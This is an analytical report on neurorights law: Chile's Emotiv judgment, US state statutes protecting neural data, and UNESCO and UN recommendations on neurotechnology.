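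The judges wrote that the brain's electrical activity used to be absolutely private and that only doctors dealt with it. They reasoned that a device that records this activity raises problems the authorities have not studied, so the competent authority must analyse the device before anyone sells or uses it in Chile. Emotiv had sold its Insight headset without that analysis and without "all the pertinent authorisations". They held that this breached numbers 1 and 4 of article 19, and added that the headset lacked a customs destination certificate.

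The result was narrower than Girardi's claim. The Court ordered the Institute of Public Health and the customs service to assess Insight within their existing powers, so that its sale, use and data handling would comply with the law. It ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored about Girardi's use of the device. It did not make the company change its privacy policy or suspend sales, or rule on freedom of conscience or property rights.

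The judges left two gaps in this reasoning. They found that selling an unassessed device was the breach, but did not explain why they also ordered the company to delete recordings. Stanford Law School, following the judiciary's own summary, reports that the Court also found a breach in the storage of the data. That would explain the order, but the judgment itself ties the breach to the sale. The judges also did not specify which authorisation Emotiv lacked, even though the Institute and the Ministry of Health had both told the Court of Appeals that selling Insight required none.

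The missing customs certificate was a minor omission. Bravo (2024), in *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas*, explains that the certificate lets goods travel from the customs area to a warehouse by a set route. Since 2018 the Institute has required it for goods of this kind, to keep track of who imports and stores them. It does not authorise the sale of a product or concern the effects of using one. Anyone who buys a device abroad for personal use must apply for the certificate, so Girardi, not Emotiv, was responsible for the omission.

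### What the judges did with the amendment

Supporters of neurorights presented the judgment as a breakthrough. Yuste told Context that it was "a real foot in the door for future brain jurisprudence". Bravo cites a 2024 article in *Nature Biotechnology* on the effects of the lawsuit as an example of this view. He notes that Girardi wrote it with members of his legal team, including Ciro Colombara, who had advised the Senate committee on the amendment. Rodriguez Astudillo (2024), a lawyer outside the case, praised the judges in *Tratamiento de los Neurodatos en Chile* for finding a way to protect privacy and dignity while there was still no implementing statute.

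A Chilean judgment binds only the parties, so this one can serve as a precedent only if later judges find it persuasive. That depends on how much they can learn from it about the amendment. Pino Pino thinks they can learn nothing, because the court mentioned the new text without interpreting its words or drawing a test from them. He sees the case as a data protection case that was about neurorights in name only.

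The first part of this criticism is mostly right. The judges quoted the amendment, described its origin and gave it a label, but they did not define "brain activity" or "the information coming from it", or say what "especially" protecting them involves. Pino Pino even gives the judges slightly too much credit when he writes that they mentioned neurorights, because the word *neuroderechos* appears nowhere in the Supreme Court's text.

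The judges' description of the text as a *direct* mandate of protection matters because the amendment's second sentence instructs Congress to regulate, and a judge could reasonably conclude that it has no effect until Congress does. The word "direct" implied that people can rely on the text now, and a future claimant can cite it. But the judges put the description in a subordinate clause and gave no reasons, so an opponent can just as easily dismiss it as a passing remark.

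Pino Pino describes the case as one about data protection, which fits the dispute better than it fits the decision. Girardi wanted a company to erase information about him, which is what data protection law is for. But the Supreme Court decided the case on research consent and product approval, which are further from his complaint. It did not decide whether Emotiv had breached Law 19.628, or whether brain recordings are personal or sensitive data. Pino Pino objects to the court's silence on the statute, and Belisario and colleagues call it a missed opportunity.

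### The orders without the amendment

The deletion order would stand even if Congress had never passed the amendment. The Court of Appeals had already ordered deletion based on Emotiv's offer. If the company had refused, Girardi could have relied on the right to deletion in Law 19.628, supported by the constitutional protection of personal data that dates from 2018. Belisario and colleagues argue that the Supreme Court should have decided the whole case on this basis. The recordings were almost certainly personal data, because they were in an account that Girardi had opened for himself. They were probably also sensitive data, since the statutory definition, which Rodriguez Astudillo reproduces, includes facts about a person's private life and their physical or psychic health. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues, who support neurorights, accept that the judges could have classed brain data as sensitive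 by interpretation. European interpreters did the same for genetic data before the legislation mentioned them.

The copies that Emotiv kept for research are a harder case because data protection law does not cover data that nobody can link to a person. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues consider the law inadequate for brain data partly for this reason. They argue that recordings that are anonymous today may become identifiable as technology improves, and that the law focuses on isolated items of data rather than what someone can infer from them. They also doubt that Emotiv's data were anonymous. The company said it kept names separately from recordings, which is pseudonymisation, and did not explain how this would prevent re-identification.

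The amendment could have added protection here, because it covers information from brain activity whether or not that information identifies anyone, and so could cover recordings that data protection law does not. The judges instead dealt with the research copies through Law 20.120, which was already fifteen years old when Congress amended the Constitution. It is also unclear whether the deletion order had any effect on these copies, since Emotiv could not have identified Girardi's if they really were anonymous.

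The court's use of Law 20.120 extended an existing right, and the extension is debatable. Article 11 covers research "on a human being", and the judges assumed without argument that this includes a company analysing recordings it already has. Belisario and colleagues complain that the judges did not explain how the statute's system of ethical review would work for a firm like Emotiv. Taken literally, article 11 requires a document signed by the participant, the head of the research and the director of the institution where it takes place, so ticking a box online would not be enough. If later courts adopted this literal reading, it would restrict headset companies more than anything else in the judgment, and it does not depend on the amendment.

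The order to assess Insight depends most on the new text. No existing rule required an authority to examine a non-medical headset before its sale. The judges inferred the need from the state's duty to anticipate the effects of new technology. Belisario and colleagues observe that the judges cited no legal basis for giving the Institute this task, and that the implementing bill would create one.

Yet the Court might have made even this order without the amendment. Article 20 lets courts take whatever measures they think necessary to protect a right. Bravo lists cases in which the Supreme Court has used that freedom to intervene in online gambling and private health insurance, and to order costly medicines for patients. Given that record, the Court could have based the same order on psychic integrity, which the Constitution already protected. The amendment did make the order easier to justify.

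The amendment's clearest effect was the lawsuit itself, because Girardi bought the headset to test the amendment. His behaviour is a poor guide to that of other headset users, however, because he had written the provision and wanted to see it applied. The lawsuit also affected Emotiv's sales. The company told Context that it had stopped selling in Chile and would resume once it could "reassert compliance" with Chilean law. Girardi had asked for a suspension of sales, but the Court had not granted it.

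### The Institute's answer

The agencies then did what the Court had asked. The customs service replied in January 2024 that it would treat Insight as a medical device if the Institute classified it as one. The Institute completed its technical report in March and decided the matter in a resolution on 31 May. It had already told the Court of Appeals that the headset did not need registration. According to Bravo, it now concluded that Insight was not a medical device, and four outside specialists it had consulted agreed. Stanford Law School explains that the classification depended on the purpose for which Emotiv markets the headset, not on whether it records brain activity.

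The Institute also pointed to a mistake in the judgment. If the headset was an instrument of research on human beings, as the judges' use of Law 20.120 implied, then the regional office of the Ministry of Health was responsible for it, not the Institute. The Institute advised the Court of Appeals to write to that office if the court wanted to pursue the point. The Supreme Court had ordered an assessment from an agency that said it had no power over the product under either set of rules.

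Bravo concludes that the judgment's main argument fails. He argues that a headset that is not a medical device cannot be a research device, so Law 20.120 does not apply and Emotiv did nothing unlawful. This does not follow, because Law 20.120 concerns what a company does with people, whatever equipment it uses, and a firm can do research with an ordinary camera. The judges objected to Emotiv's claim that it could reuse customers' data without asking, and the Institute's classification does not answer that objection.

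His criticism of the review order is stronger. He thinks the judges should have identified an error in the Institute's original view, annulled it and ordered a new one, instead of replacing it with their own. Other commentators defend the order as a use of the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before they have proof of it. Bravo quotes the Spanish lawyer Maite Sanz de Galdeano, who considers this the judgment's great contribution because the risks of neurotechnology are unknown. He objects that the health authorities were not uncertain about Insight. But they were certain only that it was not a medical product, and nothing in the answers he quotes suggests they had examined what the recordings might reveal.

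So nobody is yet responsible for the question that worried the judges. Insight produces scores as well as recordings, and Emotiv advertises that it can detect stress, relaxation and excitement. Stanford Law School finds no clear regulator for outputs of this kind when the product is not medical. The order to Emotiv covered all information connected with Girardi's use of the headset, including any stored scores, but it did nothing for other customers. A court can order a company to delete data after somebody complains, but it does not check products before they go on sale.

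### Later cases and the new data protection law

Commentary on the case by Bravo at the end of 2024, and by Belisario and colleagues and Stanford Law School in 2026, mentions no second judgment that applies the amendment. In the nearest case Bravo discusses, the Valparaíso Court of Appeals in July 2024 rejected an action over a business that gave people cryptocurrency in exchange for scans of their irises. The claimant had not proved the act in question or shown that the action was in time, and had sued the wrong defendant. The court also indicated that ordinary lawsuits were the proper route for such complaints. This is much closer to how the Santiago court treated Girardi in May 2023 than to how the Supreme Court treated him that August.

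For most users, Law 21.719 of 2024 will probably matter more than the amendment, because someone in Girardi's position could turn to the new data protection agency before going to court. Congress may still postpone the law's start from December 2026 to December 2027.

It is less certain whether the new law treats neural data as sensitive. Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo (2026) write in *Los neuroderechos ante la perplejidad de los avances científicos y tecnológicos* that data from brain devices are sensitive "in principle", but they don't tie this to a particular clause. Much will therefore depend on how the agency and the courts interpret the category. Recordings that a company can link to a customer are personal data in any case.

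The new law is clearer about Emotiv's main defence, that its data were anonymised. It defines anonymisation as an irreversible procedure that destroys the link between the data and the person. Keeping names in a separate file would not qualify, because the company could recombine the two. Data that meet the definition are no longer personal data, so a company may use them without the consent that data protection law would otherwise require. The Supreme Court's reading of the 2006 research statute therefore treats anonymised brain recordings more strictly than the new law does.

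## US state laws on neural data

Chile wrote brain activity into its Constitution and left the duties to a later statute, which it has still not passed. US states have mostly instead added neural data to the information protected by existing privacy statutes, which already imposed duties on companies. Colorado did this first, in April 2024, and California, Montana, Connecticut, Vermont and Delaware have followed. These six laws create rights in the modest sense that they protect a new category of data. None of them declares a new fundamental right, though a separate Vermont act does. A headset user gets the same rights over neural data that the statute already gave people over other information, such as a medical diagnosis.

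### What a place on the list changes

Most of these laws are part of general consumer privacy statutes with two tiers of protection. The newest such statute is Vermont's Act 145, *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026). It defines personal data as any information that a company can reasonably link to an identifiable person or their device. Consumers can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, tell it to correct or delete the data, and opt out of the data's sale or use in targeted advertising.

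Sensitive data get more protection. The company needs consent to process or sell them, and may process them only as far as its purpose reasonably requires. It must also assess the risks in writing, and the attorney general can demand that assessment during an investigation, according to *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026), an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

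The entry for neural data therefore requires a company to get a customer's consent before selling their EEG recordings. Without the entry, the company could sell the recordings until the customer objected, unless they revealed a health condition. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and neither does agreement that a company gets through "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that undermine a user's choice. The Santiago Court of Appeals thought Girardi had consented by accepting Emotiv's terms, but that acceptance would not meet Vermont's definition of consent.

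The list of sensitive data also affects which companies must comply. Act 145 normally applies to a business that handles the personal data of at least 35,000 Vermont consumers a year, but 3,000 is enough if the data are sensitive. A headset company that never sells data and has 5,000 customers in the state would fall outside the general rules if neural data were not on the list.

Act 145 exempts government bodies and most health care providers, and it does not protect people as employees. It would not apply to a haulage firm that made its drivers wear drowsiness headsets or to a police force that scanned a suspect's brain, though Chile's constitutional paragraph could apply to both. Colorado's legislators left medicine out because they found, in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024), that health privacy law already covers devices in medical settings, while wearables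 sold to consumers "operate without regulation or data protection standards".

### Vermont's separate declaration of rights

A month before Act 145 became law, Vermont had also tried something closer to the Chilean method. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), or Act 101, took effect on 18 May. In it the state recognises that each individual has six rights:

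1. Mental and neural data privacy.
2. Freedom of thought.
3. Non-discrimination in the development and application of neurotechnologies.
4. The right to change a decision about neurotechnology and to determine how to change it.
5. Protection from neurotechnological interventions of the mind and from unauthorised access to, or manipulation of, brain activity.
6. Protection from unauthorised neurotechnological changes to mental functions critical to personality.

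The act contains no definitions of key terms such as "neurotechnology", no duties for companies and no remedies. The bill originally had all three. According to a survey by the law firm Cooley (2026), that version required written informed consent before anyone recorded or shared neural data from a brain–computer interface. It also barred manufacturers from letting a device bypass a person's conscious decisions without specific consent. Violations carried penalties of up to $10,000 each, and individuals could sue. The legislature removed these provisions and asked the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to recommend protections and definitions by 15 January 2027.

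Vermont, like Chile, declared rights first and left their content for later, in Act 101. It has also passed a working privacy statute, Act 145, that covers much of the same subject. If a company sold someone's headset recordings without asking, that person could quote Act 101 but would struggle to find a duty in it that the company had breached. Act 145 would make the sale unlawful from January 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum also locates the "actionable protections" in the privacy statute. Act 101 may still help a judge interpret an unclear provision, and its rights are not limited to consumers, but the legislature has not specified whom they bind.

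### How the states define neural data

Lawmakers used the same method but defined neural data differently. The table compares the five laws enacted before Delaware's, which together contain four definitions.

| State | Nervous system | Inferences | Must the data serve to identify someone? | Control for the individual | Enforcer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Central and peripheral | No mention | Unclear | Opt-in consent | Attorney general and district attorneys | 7 August 2024 |
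| California | Central and peripheral | Excludes data inferred from non-neural information | No | Right to limit use, if the business infers characteristics | Privacy Protection Agency and attorney general | 1 January 2025 |
| Montana | Central and peripheral, without "downstream physical effects" | Excludes non-neural information | No | Opt-in consent | Attorney general | 1 October 2025 |
| Connecticut | Central | No mention | No | Opt-in consent | Attorney general | 1 July 2026 |
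| Vermont | Central | No mention | No | Opt-in consent | Attorney general | 1 January 2028 |

Colorado's bill passed with three votes against it in the House and none in the Senate, according to Law Week Colorado's *New Colorado Law Protects Consumer Biological and Neural Data* (2024). Its drafting is the most puzzling of the five. The act adds "biological data" to the list of sensitive data. These data come from measuring a person's body or its functions, and they count only if someone uses them, or intends to use them, "for identification purposes". The last sentence of the definition states that biological data "includes neural data".

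One reading applies the identification condition to neural data as well. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory 2025) takes this view and notes that the law may then cover hardly any consumer recordings, because companies do not currently use them to identify people. The other reading takes the last sentence literally, so that neural data count as biological data whatever their use. The legislators' findings support this second reading. In them, the legislators say they intend to add both biological data and neural data to the list, and they attach the identification condition only to biological data. They also say that neural data always contain information that may link them to an individual, which would make a separate identification test pointless. The literal reading fits the act's purpose better, but a company facing a penalty would have a credible argument for the narrow one.

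Colorado protects sensitive data mainly by requiring consent, yet its legislators wrote that collecting neural data "always involves involuntary disclosure of information", and that people who consent to a narrow use are unlikely to know how much they are sharing. The Council of State Governments notes that a business must also document the benefits and risks of processing such data, and its safeguards. This duty does not depend on the user's understanding.

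California's SB 1223 covers information "generated by measuring the activity" of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system and "not inferred from nonneural information". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill became law on 28 September 2024.

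California lets consumers limit how businesses use their neural data but does not require businesses to ask first. CalMatters' *SB 1223* (2024) summarises the older statute that the bill amended, under which a consumer may direct a business to use sensitive information only as necessary to provide the goods or services they expect. Victory adds that this right applies only when the business uses the information to infer characteristics about the consumer. The maker of a game that lets a player steer a drone by EEG therefore need not offer the limit unless it infers something about the player, such as their attention span.

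Montana put neural data in its Genetic Information Privacy Act instead of its general privacy law. SB 163 defines "neurotechnology data" broadly enough to cover even the activity of glial cells, which support neurons. But the duties bind only an "entity", which the legislature left defined as an organisation that sells genetic tests to consumers or that collects, uses or analyses genetic data. Read literally, the act imposes no duties on a headset company that does not handle genetic data or sell genetic tests. Victory thinks the legislators may have carried the definition over by accident. A court might interpret "entity" more broadly to serve the law's evident purpose, but the wording gives little support for that reading.

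Connecticut's SB 1295 covers any information generated by measuring the activity of the central nervous system, meaning the brain and spinal cord. Vermont's Act 145 uses the same wording.

### One stress score from three devices

Suppose three products each report that their user is "stressed". An EEG headset infers it from brain rhythms, a wristband from the electrical activity of tense forearm muscles, and a laptop camera from the user's face. Each company stores the score under the user's name, sells it to an advertiser, and is large enough to fall under every statute. The next table shows whether each law would cover the score as neural data.

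| State | EEG headset | Muscle-sensing wristband | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Yes, on the literal reading | Arguable | No |
| California | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Montana | Only if the company also handles genetic data | Probably not | No |
| Connecticut | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Vermont | Yes | Probably not | No |

A headset's recording is clearly neural data, but a score computed from it may not be. That depends on whether a conclusion drawn from a measurement is still information "generated by measuring". California's text suggests that it is, because the legislature excluded only inferences from non-neural information. Vermont's text suggests the opposite. Its definition of genetic data expressly includes anything "extrapolated, derived, or inferred" from a sample, and its list of sensitive data covers "genetic or biometric data or information derived therefrom", but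 the entry for neural data has no such extension. A company could therefore argue that the legislature deliberately left out information derived from neural data. The company would still need consent to process the recording from which it made the score, so the dispute would matter most to a buyer who held only scores and had never possessed a recording.

Companies and their customers could dispute whether the wristband's data is covered in Colorado and California. Both states' laws cover the peripheral nervous system, the nerves that run between the spinal cord and the rest of the body. A manufacturer would say that its electrodes record muscle activity, not nerve activity. A customer would answer that motor nerves drive the muscle, so the band measures their activity indirectly. In California, the manufacturer would win the case if its argument were accepted, because the score would then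 be inferred from non-neural information, which the state's law excludes. Montana's act settles the question more directly by excluding information about the physical effects of neural activity, including "motor activity", pupil dilation and breathing rate.

Connecticut and Vermont seem to exclude the wristband by leaving out the peripheral nervous system. The exclusion is not clear-cut, because the motor neurons that drive the forearm have their cell bodies in the spinal cord, which is part of the central nervous system. Victory doubts that anyone can fully separate data from the two systems.

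The camera does not measure the nervous system, and none of the five laws treats its score as neural data. This exclusion is hard to defend if the aim is to protect the privacy of people's feelings. As Victory argues, a company that infers an emotional state from heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech does much the same thing as one that measures the nervous system directly, and may learn more.

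Another entry on Vermont's list may cover all three devices. "Consumer health data" means any personal data that a company uses to identify a person's physical or mental health condition, diagnosis or status. The definition depends on how the company uses the data, whether they came from an electrode or a lens. It is unclear whether "stressed" describes someone's mental health status. A wellness company that sells the score as a guide to its customers' mental health would find it hard to argue that it doesn't. An advertising company that labels the same people "receptive to comfort food" would have a stronger argument that its label falls outside the definition. The rules on health data also apply to businesses of any size, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports similar protections in Connecticut and Maryland.

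This entry makes the neural category less important in the example. In Vermont, a headset company that tracks mental health would probably need consent even if the law did not mention neural data. The neural category matters most when a company records brain activity for purposes unrelated to health, such as gaming or testing advertisements, or keeps recordings before deciding how to use them.

### Delaware and the move towards inferences

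Delaware has gone further towards covering the conclusions companies draw from data. Its legislature passed HB 380 on 16 June 2026, and the governor signed it on 2 September, with effect from 1 January 2027 (Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, 2026). The act adds neural data to the categories for which a company needs opt-in consent. It also adds inferences from other data when a company uses them "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category. The governor's press release, *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (Delaware News, 2026), describes this as the most consequential change to the definition.

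The act's limits on sales are stricter than Vermont's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, a company may sell sensitive data only if the sale is strictly necessary for something the consumer asked for. The company must also give clear notice, obtain consent and keep a record of that consent for five years. The sale to an advertiser in the example would be unlawful even if the headset's user had consented, because selling their stress data is not strictly necessary for anything they asked for.

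In Delaware, the camera's "stressed" score counts as sensitive data if it reveals a sensitive category. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Delaware joins the "fun," amends state consumer privacy law* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists mental health "status" among these categories, so the outcome depends on the word "status", as in Vermont. Neither state's list includes moods or emotions as such. An inference clause gives companies more ways to come to hold sensitive data, but it does not add subjects to the list, and "bored", "lonely" or "easily persuaded" may not be on it. Maryland has the same kind of clause in HB 711, in force since 1 July 2026, which extends sensitive data to whatever a company infers to indicate sensitive characteristics, according to Inside Privacy's *State Comprehensive Privacy Law Round-Up* (2026).

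By the time Delaware acted, adding an entry for neural data had become routine. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, described neural data and several other new categories in its *Delaware Testimony in Support of H.B. 380* as "common-sense additions" that other states had already made. One advantage of the American method is that a state can copy an entry from another state in a single line, without needing a two-thirds vote or a theory of the mind. States can copy mistakes just as easily, though some later bills have corrected them. Illinois's SB 2994 follows Montana's genetic privacy model but redefines "entity" to include companies that sell neurotechnology, and Alabama's HB 263 borrows Colorado's definitions but treats neural data as separate from biological data throughout.

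### Regulating the source or the use

Victory argues that any definition based on the nervous system, however well drafted, will tend to be too broad or too narrow, because nerves take part in nearly everything the body does. A broad definition could cover all typing, as the wording of Chile's amendment could, and each exclusion that avoids this also leaves out information that reveals feelings. Victory adds that singling out neural data exaggerates what the devices can do and encourages "neuroessentialism", the belief that information from the nervous system is unlike all other sensitive information. José Muñoz proposed an alternative in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, in October 2026, under the title "Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from".

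A rule of this kind would treat the headset, wristband and camera companies alike, because all three infer stress and sell the result. Vermont's entry for consumer health data already works this way. California's AB 1883, a 2026 bill on workplace surveillance, comes close. It would prohibit employers from using surveillance tools that include neural data collection or emotion recognition, so an employer could not switch from measuring workers' brains to reading emotions from their faces.

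The counterargument is that a law covering neural data as a category is easier to enforce than one covering only certain uses. An investigator can tell from a headset's specifications that it records brain activity. To prove a use, the investigator has to find out what the company did with the data on its own servers. A use test can also exclude too much. If the identification condition in Colorado's law applies to neural data, it removes nearly all neural data from the law.

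Unlike a rule that applies only to uses, the source rule also protects recordings while a company stores them and waits for better decoders. Colorado's legislators had this in mind when they found that users are unlikely to understand how far others can decode their data "currently or in the future". This seems the best reason to protect neural recordings regardless of how they are used.

The line is less clear than its defenders suggest, however. It is clear for an EEG headset but not for a muscle-sensing wristband, which is the more likely consumer product. It is also unclear when one device combines several sensors. If a headset records brain rhythms, heart rate and head movement, and its software merges them into one score, a Californian regulator would have to work out which signal led the software to label the user "stressed", while the company insisted it was the heart rate. That would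 be no simpler than working out how the company uses the data.

A legislature has little reason to choose between source rules and use rules, because they address different dangers. Source rules suit stored recordings, whose future uses nobody can list, while use rules suit conclusions about people, which companies can reach by many routes. Vermont's and Delaware's statutes contain some of each, but neither lists mental states themselves, so a company can still infer a great deal about a person's mood from a camera without asking.

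### Who can bring a case

Individuals cannot sue under Vermont's Act 145. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that only the attorney general can enforce it and that, until 30 June 2029, the attorney general may give a company 60 days to correct a violation. The legislature's 2024 privacy bill would have given individuals a limited right to sue, but the governor vetoed it. In the 2026 act, the legislature states its intent to consider letting individuals sue if the attorney general does not receive enough money to enforce the law. In the same session, it allowed private suits under a new law on consumer genetic tests, so its caution did not extend to all sensitive data.

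Illinois legislators proposed much stronger protections for individuals. SB 2994, introduced in early 2026, would extend the state's 1998 genetic privacy law to neurotechnology data. According to Cooley, a claimant could recover $2,500 or actual damages, whichever is greater, for a negligent violation, and $15,000 or actual damages for an intentional or reckless one. A second bill, HB 5179, would presume at least $10,000 in damage whenever a company unlawfully transferred a person's neural data. It would also require companies to delete the data within 30 days after the person withdrew consent.

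Fixed sums matter because the harm from a leaked brain recording is hard to prove. The Santiago Court of Appeals dismissed Girardi's claim because the risks he described were abstract, and Chile's implementing bill would also require consumers to show damage. Under either Illinois bill, a claimant would not have to show what the buyer had done with the recording. But a company that made one careless sale of data from 10,000 Illinois customers could owe $25 million under SB 2994, even if no one was harmed. That risk might keep small companies, including useful ones, out of the state.

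SB 2994 would also fill gaps in the consumer statutes. It would bar employers from requesting neurotechnology data or basing decisions about staff on them, and health insurers from using them in underwriting, though an insurer could consider favourable data that a person volunteered. But the bill has Montana's exclusion for motor activity, so it would probably not cover the muscle-sensing wristband.

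These were two of nine neural data bills that Cooley counted in six states in the first six weeks of 2026. On 4 February, a Virginia subcommittee halted one of them, HB 654, which would have classed neural data as biometric data. Most of the bills relied on public enforcement. Alabama's, for instance, would let the attorney general seek up to $3,000 per violation. California's AB 1883 would also let workers sue.

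At the federal level, Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey proposed the MIND Act (Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act) in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, to study neural data and recommend how to protect them. The bill would not give headset users any rights, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

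The state laws have had little time to produce cases. In March 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised companies in *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* to expect active enforcement as more bills passed, but cited no action under the laws already in force. By then, Colorado's law had applied for nineteen months and California's for fourteen. Connecticut's took effect only in July, and Delaware's and Vermont's have yet to take effect. Until a regulator brings a case, companies will decide for themselves whether Colorado's identification condition covers their headsets and whether a wristband measures nerve activity.

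## International recommendations and the countries that followed Chile

Emotiv sold headsets in Chile from San Francisco and kept the recordings in its own cloud. National law is poorly suited to regulating this kind of trade. The Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO cite this problem as a reason for global standards, since devices cross borders and brain data can travel round the world in milliseconds. International bodies have been writing such standards since 2019, but they are all soft law, so a headset user cannot sue directly under them. Legislators elsewhere in Latin America have also drafted neurorights laws, some with Chile in mind.

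### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in Samarkand in November 2025. UN News (2025) described it as non-binding guidance that states can use as a basis for national policy. All 194 member states negotiated the text word by word, so it contains only what their governments could agree on.

The Recommendation covers neural data and any other data from which someone could infer a mental state, such as eye movements, heart rate variability and skin conductance. This is broader than the US state laws, which mostly cover only data from the nervous system. It includes all three companies in the earlier example, whose headset, wristband and camera each labelled a user "stressed". But the definition depends on what data can reveal, regardless of how the holder uses them, and most personal data can reveal something about a person's mood, including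 typing speed and late-night shopping. A definition this vague is workable in a recommendation, but a statute that required consent for all such data would amount to a new general privacy law.

UNESCO asks states to require an explicit opt-in, or some other legal basis, before anyone collects or shares data of either kind, except in life-threatening emergencies. This is weaker than Vermont's rule, because a government could comply by passing a law that allows collection without consent.

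UNESCO's provisions on work are stronger than anything in the consumer statutes. Employers should consult workers and decide jointly with them before introducing neurotechnology, and each worker should be free to opt in and later to opt out. States should forbid employers from collecting neural data outside working hours or sharing it without the worker's approval. For children, UNESCO accepts medical uses and some other well-justified ones, such as help with learning difficulties, but not devices meant to improve the performance of healthy children. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, states should also prohibit the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems and the use of neurotechnology for marketing during sleep.

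The Recommendation is based on the UN Charter and existing human rights law rather than on a new right, and Inside Privacy finds its values largely in line with established human rights principles. Under the heading of freedom of thought, the Recommendation provides that people may choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology, a freedom that neurorights advocates call cognitive liberty.

According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, regulators might cite the Recommendation when they enforce existing privacy law, or legislators might build on it. The blog gives as a precedent UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI, which it credits with partly inspiring the EU's AI Act. The example is weaker than it sounds because the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted that text, so any influence came later, while the EU institutions were amending the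 proposal.

### The Advisory Committee's study

In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council asked its Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, to study neurotechnology. The Council's resolution referred to the Secretary-General's view that the UN should consider updating or clarifying how human rights standards apply to new technology. The Committee's report, *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024), mostly clarifies how current standards apply. It goes through the rights in existing treaties one at a time and describes how a device might breach each one.

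The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds the states that have ratified it, prohibits degrading treatment and compelled self-incrimination. The committee concludes that using brain-reading techniques on detainees is plainly a prohibited form of pressure. It also considers "neurocorrectives", interventions in the brain that aim to stop people offending, inherently degrading. Other rights need more interpretation. The Covenant does not expressly mention personal integrity, so the committee derives it from the ban on torture and the right to security of the person.

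Freedom of thought, in article 18, is the hardest case. States may limit privacy for good reasons, but freedom of thought is an absolute right, so no public interest can justify interfering with it. Courts have hardly ever applied it, however. The committee therefore thinks that it needs specific standards before it can have legal effect, and that these should strengthen the right to refuse neurotechnology as an essential part of freedom of thought. Ienca and Andorno proposed the same protection in 2017 as a new right, their narrow version of cognitive liberty.

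One advantage of putting it under article 18 is that states that ratified the Covenant already owe the duty. The drawback is that a court cannot weigh an absolute right against anything, so the outcome depends on what counts as interference. If any outside influence on the mind counted, advertising would be unlawful. The committee recognises that someone must decide which influences are impermissible, but it doesn't propose a test. Ienca and Andorno proposed one for mental integrity, limiting that right to protection against interventions that directly access and manipulate neural signals.

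The committee is less careful with facts than with law. It says neurotechnologies generally make it possible to access thoughts without consent, but accepts two paragraphs later that "mind-reading" is not yet achievable. It also states that neuromarketing, which uses brain responses to design advertising, has shaped people's opinions, but its only cited source on the field is a 2019 magazine article.

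The Human Rights Council Advisory Committee and UNESCO disagree about monitoring workers' brains. The committee thinks it could hardly ever be justified, even for safety, while UNESCO would allow it if workers freely agree. The national commissions mention fatigue monitoring for lorry drivers as a possible benefit. The committee's position is easier to defend for productivity scores, because an employee can seldom refuse a manager without consequences, than for fatigue monitoring, because a drowsy driver also endangers everyone else on the road.

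The UN's special rapporteur on privacy, Ana Brian Nougrères, followed in January 2025 with principles drawn from the existing right to privacy. According to Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo, she calls for each country to have a regulatory framework and treats neural data as highly sensitive. People could withdraw consent at any time, unless the data can no longer be linked to their identity. This exception, which the Chilean Supreme Court did not allow, would help a company that, like Emotiv, claims to have anonymised its research copies.

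### The Secretary-General on criminal justice

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on neurotechnology in the justice system. António Guterres's answer, *Human rights in the administration of justice* (A/81/351), is dated 27 August 2026 and makes ten recommendations. Inside BCI (2026), a trade publication, describes five of them in detail:

1. States should prohibit compulsory or coercive uses of neurotechnology in the justice system. These include lie detection, predictions about a person, decoders that claim to read thoughts or memories, and devices that alter brain activity.
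2. They should prohibit its use for torture or social control, and exclude neural data obtained through ill-treatment or in breach of freedom of thought from all proceedings.
3. Any other use should require free, informed and revocable consent, with access to an independent lawyer, and courts should examine that consent very strictly.
4. Independent scientists should review the validity and reliability of any such evidence before a court admits it.
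5. States should class neural data as especially sensitive, give them "the highest level of legal protection", and limit how anyone collects, sells, shares, keeps or reuses them.

Guterres takes a stricter position on compulsory brain scans than Ienca and Andorno, who were among the first to propose a right to mental privacy. They were open to court-ordered scans in serious cases, as with DNA tests. He would prohibit them, and he relies on existing rights such as privacy, freedom of thought and a fair trial. India's Supreme Court also relied on existing rights in 2010, when it ruled against compulsory brain-wave tests. A new right therefore does not necessarily give stronger protection than existing ones, and much depends on its exceptions.

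His recommendations on consent are harder to apply. Someone offered a brain test in a police station can reasonably fear that refusing will look like guilt. But a complete ban would stop innocent suspects from volunteering, and Inside BCI reports that some suspects in India do ask for such tests to clear their names. The requirement of scientific review may matter more in practice, since a court that applied it seriously would probably exclude most of these tests, whoever asked for them.

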